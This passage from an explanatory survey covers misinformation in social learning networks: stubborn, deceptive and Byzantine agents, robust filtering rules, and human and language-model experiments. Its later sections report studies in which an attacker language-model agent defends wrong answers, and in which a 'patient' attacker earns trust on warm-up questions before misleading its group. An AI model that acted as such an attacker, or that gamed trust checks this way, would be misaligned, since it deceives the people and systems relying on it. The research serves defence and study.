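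The average opinion across all versions was 0.51, but in individual versions it ranged from 0.03 to 0.97. Misinformation, the average squared distance between opinions and the truth, averaged 0.08 and reached 0.23, close to the possible maximum of 0.25. Polarisation, which is highest when the population splits into two equal groups at opposite extremes, averaged 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never exceeded 0.16. These societies were usually more misled than divided. When one bot was much more influential than the other, it pulled nearly everybody towards its side, which raised misinformation and lowered polarisation. When both became more influential, polarisation rose and misinformation fell.

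Azzimonti and Fernandes attribute the lower misinformation to evenly matched bots offsetting each other, which makes the honest signals more important. The backward walk suggests a different explanation. The bots' growing counts eventually swamp the honest tosses, so in the long run an agent's opinion depends only on how often its walks end at each bot. By round 1,000, honest tosses make up only about 1% of a typical agent's counts. The average opinion should then be close to the share of followers who follow the heads bot. If that share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its average squared distance from 0.5 is 1/12, or 0.083, almost exactly the reported misinformation. Evenly matched bots produce accurate opinions here because the truth is halfway between them. If the truth were 0.8, opinions would be much the same and most would be wrong.

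### Can a truthful stubborn agent cancel a false one?

Suppose Ann uses the log-linear rule and hears both Carol, with weight w₁ and log-odds s₁, and Dan, with weight w₂ and log-odds s₂. Her average log-odds for the true state are

average L = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + 0.081)/(w₁ + w₂)

If Carol gives the true state a probability of 0.1, Dan gives it 0.9 and both have the same weight, their opinions cancel, but their combined weight still makes Ann's old tosses gradually lose their influence on her belief. If each has a weight of 5%, her average log-odds are 0.081/0.1 = 0.81, which corresponds to a 69% belief in the true state, and she favours the truth in about 81% of rounds. With Carol alone, the corresponding belief would be 36%, and with neither of them Ann would become certain of the truth.

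Dan helps only if his log-odds are higher than Ann's average would be without him, because the new average lies between the two. When Carol has a weight of 1%, Ann's own tosses already bring her to a belief of 99.7%. If Dan joins with the same weight, her belief falls to 98.3%, even though he is right and Carol is wrong.

If Carol rules out the true state completely, no finite log-odds from Dan can help Ann under this rule. Under the linear rule, opposite certainties partly balance. If Carol is certain of the falsehood, Dan is certain of the truth and each has a weight of 5%, Ann's average belief in the truth is between 0.50 and 0.71. Their opposing influence prevents her from ever settling on the truth or the falsehood.

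The balance is more fragile if both claims keep growing, as bots' claims do. Under the log-linear rule, Ann is then like a receiver between two rival sending groups, and she ends up siding with the claim that has the larger product of weight and growth rate. Her own coin determines the outcome only if the two products are exactly equal.

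## Updating rules that withstand stubborn and deceptive agents

Stubborn agents can in principle be recognised, because their beliefs never change in response to what their neighbours report. An agent that follows the updating rule but deliberately misreads its own evidence is harder to spot, because it does respond to its neighbours, and it can do as much harm. Regular agents can protect themselves against both kinds by changing the updating rule, but only if they hear from enough well-informed sources.

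### Agents who update on false likelihoods

*Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) studies strongly connected networks whose members use the log-linear rule to decide between two states. Some members are adversaries who want the group to settle on the false state, although they do not know which state is false. They receive signals and pool their neighbours' beliefs like everyone else, but they apply Bayes' rule with false likelihoods, which are made-up probabilities of each signal under each state.

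Suppose Carol has the same kind of coin as Ann and Bob but swaps its two likelihoods, so that she counts heads as tails and tails as heads. Each of her tosses then adds 0.081 on average to the log-odds of the false state. If the coin favoured tails instead, her swap would add the same amount to the log-odds of the state that favours heads, so Carol can work against the truth without knowing which state is true.

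Under the log-linear rule, everybody's log-odds grow at the average rate of the evidence, weighted by centrality. False evidence enters this average with a minus sign, so the whole network becomes certain of the false state if

Σ vᵢhᵢ over honest agents < Σ vⱼgⱼ over adversaries

and certain of the true one if the inequality points the other way. Here v is an agent's centrality, hᵢ is the relative entropy of an honest agent's signals, and gⱼ is the average evidence for the false state that adversary j gets out of one signal. The adversaries end up with the same belief as everyone else, because they pool beliefs too. If Carol succeeds, she becomes certain of the falsehood herself.

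An adversary can make g much larger than any honest h. Suppose Carol gives a probability of only ε to heads in the state that favours heads, and to tails in the state that favours tails. The table shows the centrality she needs if everyone else has the usual coin and reads it honestly.

| ε | False evidence per toss | Centrality needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (a plain swap) | 0.081 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 16% |
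| 0.01 | 0.92 | 8.1% |
| 0.000001 | 2.76 | 2.9% |

In a group of three equals, Carol has a centrality of one third, so a plain swap fails. With ε = 0.1 she succeeds, because she contributes 0.146 per round to the average while Ann and Bob together contribute 0.054.

Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2020), in *Social Learning under Inferential Attacks*, prove that one adversary with informative signals can always find false likelihoods that mislead the network in both states. To do so, it must know how much evidence the honest agents collect in each state, weighted by centrality. Its signals must be informative because it needs some evidence of which state is true. If Carol's coin were fair in both states, any false likelihoods would push the group in the same direction in both, which would be toward the truth in one of them.

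An adversary who knows nothing about the network can still use Carol's strategy from the table, giving each signal the lowest allowed probability in the state that is more likely to produce it. Ntemos and colleagues derive this as the best strategy on average over the two states. It fails if the adversary has too little centrality.

They say these adversaries blend in because they follow the same protocol as everyone else. This is convincing for a plain swap but less so for the extreme cases. With ε = 0.01, a single toss changes the odds Carol reports by a factor of 99, compared with 1.5 if she were honest. An adversary with little influence has to behave conspicuously. If Carol's centrality were 0.1%, she would need an ε of about 10⁻¹⁷⁶, and her reports would jump between near-certainties from one round to the next.

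The same condition covers an honest agent whose likelihoods someone else has tampered with. The plain min rule does not protect against false likelihoods either. Carol's private record drives her belief in the true state towards zero, and everyone else copies the low value. If her false evidence accumulates faster than the evidence of the best-informed honest agent, the group settles on the falsehood, however small her centrality is.

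### Agents who may send anything

Researchers who design protective rules usually assume the worst kind of adversary, called a Byzantine agent. The name comes from a computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the model of Mitra and colleagues, Byzantine agents know the true state, the network, the updating rule and every message. They can coordinate, send any report and tell different neighbours different things. Stubborn agents, bots whose claims keep growing and agents with false likelihoods are all special cases, so a rule that withstands Byzantine agents withstands them too.

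The only limit on the Byzantine agents is that each regular agent has at most f of them as neighbours. The regular agents know f but not which of their neighbours are Byzantine. Because the limit applies to each neighbourhood separately, a large network can contain many Byzantine agents. With f = 1, for example, there could be thousands, as long as no regular agent has more than one as a neighbour.

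### The min rule with a filter

Under the plain min rule, a single neighbour who gives the true state zero probability can veto it. Mitra and colleagues remove this veto by having each regular agent ignore the most extreme reports. In every round, the agent takes these steps:

1. It updates its private record on its own signal by Bayes' rule, as before.
2. For each state separately, it sorts its neighbours' reported beliefs and discards the f highest and the f lowest.
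3. It takes the minimum of the remaining reports and its own private belief in that state.
4. It rescales these minimums so that they add up to one, and reports the result.

An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours would have no reports left after step 2, so it ignores its neighbours and reports its private record.

Suppose f = 1 and Bob, who has no coin, hears Ann, Dan and Carol. Ann and Dan have coins and report honestly, while Carol is certain of the falsehood.

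| | True state | False state |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's report | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dan's report | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Carol's report | 0 | 1 |
| Report left after filtering | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bob's private belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bob's new belief | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Under the plain rule, Carol's report of zero would rule out the true state, but here Bob discards it because it is the lowest report on that state. When Ann later reports 0.999 and Dan 0.99, Bob's belief in the truth rises to 0.98.

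Carol could instead choose a report that survives the filter, but it would do little damage. If a Byzantine report survives, the agent has discarded f reports above it and f below it. At most f − 1 of the other neighbours are Byzantine, so at least one discarded report on each side comes from a regular neighbour. Every report the agent uses therefore lies between the reports of two regular neighbours. In the example, the remaining report on the true state is always between 0.8 and 0.9, whatever Carol sends.

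This also keeps the regular agents' belief in the truth above a positive lower bound. The plain min rule guarantees such a bound when every agent follows it. Here the guarantee covers only the regular agents, and it holds because the surviving reports are never below the lowest regular report.

The smallest report left after step 2 is the (f + 1)th lowest overall, so discarding the f highest reports never changes the result. An agent therefore loses its belief in a state only if its own evidence counts against that state or at least f + 1 of its neighbours report low belief in it, and at least one of those neighbours must be regular.

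### How many informed neighbours the filter needs

Under the plain rule, one informed agent is enough to teach the whole network. The filter requires more, because it treats a liar's extreme report the same as one from somebody who knows the truth. Suppose Bob and Eve have no coins, and each hears Ann, Carol and the other. Ann is honest and has ruled out the false state, while Carol lies and reports a belief of 1 in it. Bob discards Ann's report on the false state because it is the lowest and Carol's because it is the highest, which leaves Eve's 0.5. Eve is likewise left with Bob's 0.5, so both remain at even odds forever.

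Mitra and colleagues prove that every regular agent learns the truth if the network is "strongly (2f + 1)-robust" for every pair of states. To test this for two states, mark every agent whose own signals distinguish them. Then mark any agent who hears at least 2f + 1 marked agents, and repeat. The condition holds if every agent ends up marked. In the failed example, the process stops at once because Bob and Eve each hear only two marked agents, Ann and Carol, when they need three. If both also hear Dan, who has a coin, they learn the truth.

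If an agent hears 2f + 1 marked agents, at least f + 1 of them are regular, and all of these regular agents eventually report a tiny belief in the false state. The smallest report left after the agent discards the f lowest is therefore still tiny, so the agent gives up the false state too. It then counts as a reliable source for others, and the process continues.

Therefore, if some agent cannot distinguish two states alone, at least 2f + 1 others must be able to, which is three agents for f = 1 and 21 for f = 10. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours must be able to distinguish every pair of states alone. Checking these conditions takes little computing time even in a large network, if someone knows all the links and which signals each agent receives.

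Some such redundancy is unavoidable. If Bob hears only Ann and Carol, who contradict each other, and knows only that one of them may be lying, he cannot determine whom to believe under any updating rule. The condition is sufficient, but Mitra and colleagues do not show that learning fails in every network that violates it.

### What the filter costs

The filter lowers the guaranteed learning rate from that of the best-informed agent to that of the least informed regular agent who can distinguish the two states. Suppose Dan's coin lands heads with probability 0.55 or 0.45, depending on the state, so that its relative entropy is 0.020, compared with 0.081 for Ann's. As long as Carol keeps reporting 1 for the false state, Bob discards Ann's low report and relies on Dan's. His belief in the false state then takes about 230 rounds to fall to 1%, compared with 57 under the plain rule without Carol.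 Learning can slow in this way even if nobody lies, because agents always discard the lowest reports.

Agents also have to choose f well. If two of Bob's three neighbours are liars and he has set f to 1, both lowest reports on the true state are zero. He discards only one, and the other still vetoes the true state. If he sets f to 2, he needs five neighbours, so he ignores all three and learns nothing. The filter protects Bob against f adversaries but fails against f + 1, whereas under the linear rule each additional bot does some additional harm. Engineers may be able to estimate how many of their sensors could fail at once, but a social media user has no good way to know f, and an adversary who can buy links will try to exceed it.

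The filter also keeps no record from earlier rounds of who has misled the agent, unlike the trust mechanisms that researchers have tested on language models.

Mitra and colleagues illustrate the rule with nine agents in three groups of three, who have to identify which of three states is true. Only the first group can tell the first two states apart. From round 20 on, one agent in the second group reports a belief of 0.1 in the true state and 0.45 in each false one. The regular agents learn the truth under the filtered min rule but not under the linear or log-linear rules. The example shows the weakness of averaging more clearly than the value of the filter, because the agents would probably have learned the truth under the plain min rule too. An adversary with a fixed belief above zero only delays learning under that rule. An adversary who reported zero would have been a harder test.

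### Filtering averages instead of minimums

Before this work, Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya had developed a protected rule that still combines beliefs by averaging. Each agent following the rule chooses a point that is certain to be an average of its regular neighbours' beliefs, without knowing which neighbours are regular.

When beliefs are single numbers, an agent can guard against f adversaries by discarding the f highest and f lowest values it receives. But a belief over many states is a point in several dimensions, where "highest" and "lowest" have no clear meaning. The agent can instead use a Tverberg partition, which divides its neighbours' points into f + 1 groups such that some point is a weighted average of each group. Since f adversaries can be in at most f groups, at least one group consists only of regular agents, and the common point is a weighted average of their beliefs.

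In d dimensions, such a division always exists if there are at least (d + 1)f + 1 points. That is 2f + 1 points for a single number and 10f + 1 for ten states, which take nine log-odds to describe, so an agent guarding against one liar among ten states needs 11 reports. Mitra and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that no known method could find the division efficiently for every number of dimensions, and each agent would have to find a new division in every round.

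Su and Vaidya also describe a version that compares the states two at a time. Each comparison involves only one number, which is easy to filter. With ten states there are 45 pairs to compare, while the filtered min rule needs two lists of ten beliefs. An agent may also discard different neighbours for different pairs, so its log-odds for A against B and for B against C may not add up to its log-odds for A against C. No single set of probabilities then fits all three.

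Averaging still has the advantage when many regular agents each have a little evidence. A filtered average may then be right more often in the early rounds, even though it takes more computation.

Ntemos and colleagues criticise protective rules of this kind because an agent that allows for more adversaries has to discard more reports, so it needs many neighbours. They consider the network requirements strict even in the improved versions.

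Other recent work concerns robustness to chance, such as the order in which agents act. In *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks*, Guo, Xiong and Gao study agents who each make one prediction about a yes-or-no question, using a private signal and the predictions of neighbours who went before them. Small changes in the order, the links or the strength of the signals can keep such a network from finding the truth, and the paper looks for networks that succeed when the order is random. Because the agents predict only once, the results do not carry over to agents who keep updating.

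### Working out who drives whom

An observer such as a platform could, rather than change the updating rule, try to identify which sources shape people's beliefs. Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Graph Influence from Social Interactions*, study when this is possible from the receivers' beliefs alone. They assume the log-linear rule, under which each receiver ends up certain of one state.

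The useful information lies in how fast the receiver gives up the other states. If Dₖ(θ) is the penalty that measures how badly state θ fits the senders' data, weighted by their influence, the receiver's belief in θ falls exponentially at the rate

Dₖ(θ) − Dₖ(chosen state)

In the earlier example with centres at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, Ann chose −Δ, which had a penalty of 0.33Δ², compared with 1.67Δ² for +Δ. Her belief in +Δ therefore falls at a rate of 1.33Δ². This rate should equal 2Δ²(2x − 1), where x is Carol's share of the influence on Ann, including the part that reaches Ann through Bob. The observer can therefore work out that x = 5/6.

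With H possible states, the observer gets H − 1 rates and also knows that the influences add up to one, which gives H equations with one unknown for each sending group. The observer can therefore find all the influences only if there are at least as many states as sending groups. A yes-or-no question has two states, so there can be at most two groups.

Even with enough states, the method can fail. When everybody uses the same family of Gaussian distributions and the groups differ only in their means, Matta and colleagues prove that the method works for two sending groups and never for more, because the rates then depend on the senders only through the influence-weighted average of their means. For example, if three groups promote means of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, influences of 40%, 20% and 40% produce the same rates as influences of 10%, 80% and 10%, since the weighted average is zero in both cases.

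The problem almost always becomes solvable if the groups' signal models differ in less regular ways. In one simulation, Matta and colleagues took centres that were 1 apart, shifted each group's assumed centres at random by at most 0.1, and recovered the influence of all three groups. With shifts this small, the equations are nearly redundant, so slight errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the estimated influences, and the observer has to watch for a long time to measure the rates accurately enough.

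A bigger obstacle in practice is that the observer must know what kind of data each group sends and how the group interprets them. A sender who fabricates data would hide this information. The method also measures influence, not honesty, so it cannot distinguish a trusted expert from a successful propagandist. Its main use would be to find people who depend almost entirely on one source, so that a platform might connect them to other sources.

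Under the linear rule and total influence, the observer can read each sending group's share of the influence directly from the receiver's final beliefs when each group promotes a different state, because the receiver's belief in a state then equals the share of the group promoting it.

### Raising the general level of sophistication

*As strong as the weakest node* (Mueller-Frank, 2024) shows that one agent who processes information less carefully can be enough to make a group vulnerable to misinformation, even if most of its members are careful. The model's agents are either "identity social learners", who follow a simpler method, or "quasi-Bayesian", who follow a more sophisticated one. Without misinformation, both behave exactly like DeGroot's averagers. Misinformation is a wrong prior belief held with a certain perceived precision.

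If at least one misinformed agent uses the simpler method, everyone's opinions in the network converge to the misinformation, including those of the sophisticated agents. This happens even if the perceived precision of the misinformation is infinitesimally small, meaning the agent finds it barely credible. If only sophisticated agents are exposed, misinformation with such low perceived precision does not have this effect.

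A tiny influence may take a very long time to prevail, as with a stubborn agent under ordinary averaging. Suppose a thousand people all average one another's opinions, and one of them also mixes in 0.1% of a fixed false opinion every round. The group's distance to that opinion then takes almost 700,000 rounds to halve.

In *Misinformation in social networks* (2026), the business school IESE's account of the research, Mueller-Frank concludes that society should shield its most vulnerable members from misinformation and teach them to process information better. The account also warns that whoever polices misinformation gains great power and may use it to censor accurate information.

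The theory only partly supports the advice about education. The guarantee for sophisticated agents covers infinitesimal misinformation, not strong false beliefs. Mueller-Frank also proves that, for a general class of updating functions, a certain kind of infinitesimal change to any one agent's function makes the group's final consensus extremely fragile. So education may remove one weakness but still leave the network vulnerable.

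### Teaching people that some news is false

Another common remedy is to warn people about misinformation so that they account for it. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* (Mostagir and Siderius, 2022) compares two large societies trying to learn which of two states, L or R, is true. Each person receives one message and then sees everyone else's beliefs. Members of the naive society take their messages at face value and average their beliefs. Members of the sophisticated society are full Bayesians who know how much of the news is misinformation, but not how much of the misinformation favours each side.

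In the main example, L is true, a quarter of all messages are misinformation, and the other messages are right 60% of the time. Suppose that 64% of the misinformation favours R. The share of all messages that favour L is then

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.54

The naive society reaches an average belief in R of 0.495, just below one half, so everyone correctly chooses L.

The Bayesians also see that 54% of the messages favour L, but they can explain this in two ways. L may be true, with 64% of the misinformation favouring R, or R may be true, with only 4% of the misinformation favouring it:

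0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.54

If people consider every division of the misinformation equally likely in advance, the two explanations are equally good, and each person returns to their initial belief. People who favoured R at the start can attribute the evidence for L to misinformation. More messages would not help, because they would contain the same mixture. Mostagir and Siderius call this "endogenous stubbornness". These agents update perfectly but behave as if they were stubborn.

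If the misinformation is divided at random, the Bayesian society fails 40% of the time and the naive one 20%. Mostagir and Siderius prove that the Bayesian society fails more often whenever the share of misinformation exceeds a threshold, provided that initial beliefs are symmetric and that any initial belief and any division of the misinformation are possible. With these numbers, the threshold is one message in six. Neither society fails when the share is below the threshold, and the Bayesian society fails exactly twice as often as the naive one when it is above.

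The result depends heavily on counting a society as failed if even one member chooses the wrong state. When the naive society fails, everybody is wrong, because they all hold the same belief. When the Bayesian society fails in this example, its members return to their initial beliefs, half of which were right. The average share of people who choose wrongly is therefore 20% in both societies, even though sophistication makes agreement on the truth less likely.

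The distinction between naive and Bayesian societies still matters for problems that require nearly everyone to act, such as vaccination, and for choosing whom to address. Greater polarisation in initial beliefs makes the Bayesian society fail more often but hardly affects the naive one. Someone who wants to spread the truth in a naive society should address moderates who lean the wrong way, because a message changes their beliefs most. In a Bayesian society, the best targets are extremists on the wrong side, because they are the most inclined to explain the evidence away.

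Filtering would not solve this problem, since it protects an agent against neighbours' false reports but relies on private evidence being honest. If more than 80% of the misinformation in the example favours R, most of the news favours R too. If agents took a steady stream of such news at face value, nearly all of their private records would settle on the falsehood, and their neighbours' reports would only confirm it.

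## Whether people and language models update as the models assume

All the results so far depend on regular agents following a particular updating rule. Economists have tested this by putting people into small artificial networks and comparing their guesses with those that averaging and Bayes' rule would produce. In 2026, several teams ran similar tests on groups of language models, some of which included a stubborn agent.

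### Villagers and students

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran the same game with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Seven people played each game, seated apart, each with a map of the network that showed their own place in it. The experimenters chose at random between a bag with five yellow balls and two blue ones and a bag with two yellow balls and five blue ones. Each player received one private signal, correct with probability 5/7, and guessed which bag had been chosen. In every later round, the players saw all their neighbours' earlier guesses and guessed again. A game lasted six rounds on average, and correct guesses earned money.

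Players could pass on only a colour, not a probability, so averaging here means following the majority of one's own and one's neighbours' latest guesses. A majority can get stuck where an average of probabilities would not. Suppose Ann, Bob and Eve all hear one another, and each also hears two outsiders. If all three guess blue in some round, each of them counts at least three blue votes out of five, so they all keep guessing blue, whatever the outsiders guess. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call such a group a clan, meaning that each member has at least as many links inside it as outside. To everyone else, a clan stuck on the wrong colour looks like several stubborn agents who agree. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the information networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right six times in ten, 20–25% of households got stuck on average.

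The experiment used networks in which averaging and Bayes' rule often lead to different guesses. The table shows how often players departed from what Bayesian players would do.

| Situation | Bayesian players would | Villagers who did not | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan agrees on the wrong colour | Change their guess later | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A neighbour sees everything the player sees, and more | Copy that neighbour | 82.9% | 54.5% |
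| The player can work out which colour most signals favoured | Stick to that colour | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| A neighbour sees nothing that the player does not | Ignore that neighbour's changes | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The villagers' behaviour fits averaging closely, even though they could see the full record of their neighbours' guesses. This is good evidence for imperfect recall, at least in this group. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, but the estimates are rough. The standard error for the students is 18 percentage points, so their share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%. Players also made mistakes under either rule. In the second round, when both rules recommend following the local majority, they went against it about 13% of the time.

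Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, corrected one of the theoretical benchmarks by showing that copying a better-informed neighbour is always optimal only if that neighbour is also better informed than all the player's other neighbours. The correction changes the advice for one position in one of the three networks. They point out that it does not change any of the experimental results.

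### Where averaging fails to fit people

*Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (Grimm and Mengel, 2020) also used groups of seven, with weaker signals that were right with probability 4/7. The experiments varied the network and how much participants knew about it. Averaging fitted more individual decisions than Bayes' rule did, but each model correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the beliefs that groups agreed on. A rule can therefore describe most individual decisions and still predict the group's final belief poorly.

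Knowledge of the network also changed the share of correct guesses, which should not happen if people just average what they hear. Grimm and Mengel found that participants gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. So people can partly avoid counting the same toss twice, which the assumption of imperfect recall rules out.

Larger groups depart from both models. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), eighteen people played a similar game on seven networks, with signals that were right 70% of the time, until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. More than 92% of first guesses followed the player's own signal. After that, players whose neighbours outvoted them kept their first guess too often, although less so when the majority was large. They also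 copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. Agranov and colleagues report that neither model fits, even with random mistakes, a higher weight on one's own opinion or a mixture of Bayesian and averaging players.

This reluctance to move was especially harmful in people at the centre. In one network, nine people all heard one another, and nine others heard only the hub, who was one of the first nine. In a second version of the game, the hub received no signal and everybody knew it. This removed over 70% of the errors that hubs had made when their own signal was in the minority, and the others copied the hub more often. Hubs in the first version didn't mean to mislead anyone, but they gave their own signal too much weight, and people seem to have distrusted them for it.

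Because of the same reluctance, averaging probably exaggerates how easily people would follow a stubborn agent. The reluctance also makes people who start out wrong slower to correct themselves. These experiments do not directly measure how easily people follow a stubborn agent, because Chandrasekhar and colleagues and Agranov and colleagues filled every position with participants who were paid for being right, and none were instructed to hold a fixed opinion.

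### One signal is not a stream

In all these games, players received evidence only once, at the start. The games therefore test how people combine opinions, but not how they combine a neighbour's opinion with new evidence of their own, which regular agents do in every round of most models in this field. Players also could not become certain of the truth, however well they updated. Seven signals that are each right with probability 5/7 favour the right bag only 89% of the time, so even a group that pooled them perfectly would be wrong in about one game in nine.

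This matters most when a stubborn agent is present. The weight others must give it before its false belief prevails depends on how fast new evidence arrives, so an experiment with a single signal cannot locate that threshold. New evidence could also break a clan's mistaken agreement, because members who kept drawing balls would eventually have their own reason to doubt the colour they agreed on.

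Group size and the form of the messages also affect how people update. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which groups of three behaved much like Bayesians, while groups of four who exchanged numbers counted the same information twice. Outside the laboratory, people can also say where they heard something, which they cannot do with a coloured guess.

### Language models that fit Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics

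Researchers can pair language models with a stubborn neighbour more easily than they can pair people with one. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of four, six or eight language-model agents answer multiple-choice questions, some that needed common sense and others about which software tool suited a task. One agent was an attacker instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. In each of ten rounds, the agents read their neighbours' messages and reported new probabilities for the possible answers.

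Abedini and colleagues gave the agents no opinion formula. Afterwards, they fitted the reported probabilities with Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, in which agents stay partly attached to their first opinion. They then fitted the formula to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three. The table gives the results for common-sense questions first and tool questions second. R² is the share of the variation that the formula accounts for.

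| Model | R², all rounds | R², predicted rounds | Mean squared error of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 / 0.982 | 0.966 / 0.962 | 0.0036 / 0.0040 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 / 0.978 | 0.965 / 0.968 | 0.0025 / 0.0023 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 / 0.976 | 0.945 / 0.945 | 0.0049 / 0.0047 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 / 0.947 | 0.927 / 0.903 | 0.0069 / 0.011 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 / 0.944 | 0.857 / 0.899 | 0.014 / 0.011 |
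| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 / 0.851 | 0.772 / 0.766 | 0.030 / 0.031 |

Taking square roots gives a typical error in the predicted probability of about 5 percentage points for Qwen3 and 17 or 18 for Ministral, the smallest model.

The formula also predicts where an attacker does most harm. Suppose six agents form a star with the attacker at the centre, and each of the others gives weight ψ to what it hears and 1 − ψ to its first opinion. The attacker's share of the group's average opinion is then 1/6 + (5/6)ψ, or 58% if ψ is one half. With the same ψ, the share is 31% if everyone hears everyone with equal weights, and 23% if the attacker is at the edge of the star. In the experiments, attackers led 65%, 33% and 24% of initially correct agents to switch to a wrong answer in these three cases. The two measures are different, so the close agreement in size is partly luck, but the formula predicts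 the order correctly. Larger groups were generally harder to mislead, though extra members helped least when the attacker was at the centre.

### Trust weights against a stubborn agent

Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence that lowers the attacker's weight. The system's owner tests the agents on questions with known answers, prints a trust score beside each agent's messages and tells the readers to rely on agents with high scores. In the warm-up version, ten test questions set the scores permanently. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. In the version with random checks, all scores start at 0.5 and the owner updates them on a random fifth of the real questions.

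The table shows how often the attacker succeeded. A patient attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts to mislead the others only afterwards.

| Attacker | Defence | Ministral | Qwen3 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always wrong | Random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always wrong | Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
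| Patient | Warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Patient | Warm-up and random checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Against a patient attacker, frozen trust scores are much worse than no scores, because the agents are instructed to believe the attacker. Random checks undo much of the damage, but with GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS and MiniMax the attacker still does better than against an undefended group. The method also requires an owner who knows some of the right answers. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who wants to mislead the group on only one subject could earn full trust on all the others.

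*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each start with one noisy signal about a number. The system ranks messages by importance and shows each agent only the top ones. If this selection is narrow, nearly everyone reads the same few prominent agents, and the group is no more accurate than a handful of individuals, however large it is. The paper proposes a remedy that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Each source receives a penalty that rises with the attention it gets and lowers its weight with every reader, until all sources have equal influence. This limits prominence, but it doesn't distinguish prominent liars from prominent experts.

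### Beliefs that averaging cannot produce

Under Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, opinions always stay within the range of the initial opinions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models' opinions often leave this range. Three agents in a ring, each hearing from one other agent, diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their answers over five rounds. In 90 runs with three models, the probability of the right disease often rose above the highest value any agent had initially given it.

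Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a belief that the agent never states but that keeps pulling on its opinion. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 0.5 and both have a hidden anchor at 0.9. If each moves 35% of the remaining distance to the anchor in every round, about the strength Pokharel and Dantu estimated, both are at 0.64 after one round and 0.85 after five. Averaging alone would leave them at 0.5. We can picture Ann's anchor as another stubborn agent whom only she can hear.

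To test the idea, they fitted each formula to some runs and predicted the changes in belief in another run on the same disease. For Llama-3.1-70B, the hidden-anchor formula had an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.04 for Friedkin–Johnsen. For Qwen3-32B, both formulas had an R² near 0.1. For gpt-oss-20b, Friedkin–Johnsen had an R² of 0.12 and the hidden-anchor formula −0.94, far worse than always predicting the average change.

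These figures need not contradict an R² above 0.9, because the two studies measure different things. Abedini and colleagues score how well a formula reproduces beliefs, and Pokharel and Dantu score how well it reproduces changes in belief. If an agent reports 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80, a formula that predicts no change reproduces the beliefs very well but explains none of the changes. Abedini and colleagues also predicted the end of a conversation from its earlier rounds, when opinions have usually almost settled, while Pokharel and Dantu predicted a new conversation. The model families matter too. Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which appear in both studies, showed little or no sign of a hidden anchor that carried over to new runs. Llama did show one, but it was not among the six families that Abedini and colleagues tested.

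Beliefs can also move outside the starting range without a hidden anchor. Two agents who each reach 0.7 from independent evidence should both move to about 0.84 after hearing each other, because each has evidence the other lacked. Language models exchange reasons as well as probabilities, so an argument that is new to the listener can work like a private signal.

### Groups that drift towards false claims

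Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the updating rule directly. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems, each received a prior probability for a claim and then a peer's opinion. Over 73,080 measurements, between 22% and 68% of a model's updates fell outside the range between the two opinions. Some of these updates reflect drift, since a model may report a different probability when asked again without hearing from anyone. Counting only updates that left the range in the direction opposite to the drift, the share is 4% to 38%. When the two opinions were far apart, the model moved away from its peer 5% to 24% of the time, which no weighted average of the two opinions can reproduce.

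Small drifts add up over many rounds. For four of the eight models, groups ended up believing false claims, for example that goldfish have a three-second memory. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, became more confident at about the same rate whether a claim was true or false. Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in true claims and less confident in false claims, so its groups rejected the false ones. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B adopted false claims while the 3B version rejected them.

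Dhayalkar simulated the largest populations, of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds, from a table of each model's measured responses rather than by running the language models. Groups of 12 real language-model agents, run for eight rounds, gave similar results. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B assigned false claims average final probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79. Changing the network moved a model's final belief by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

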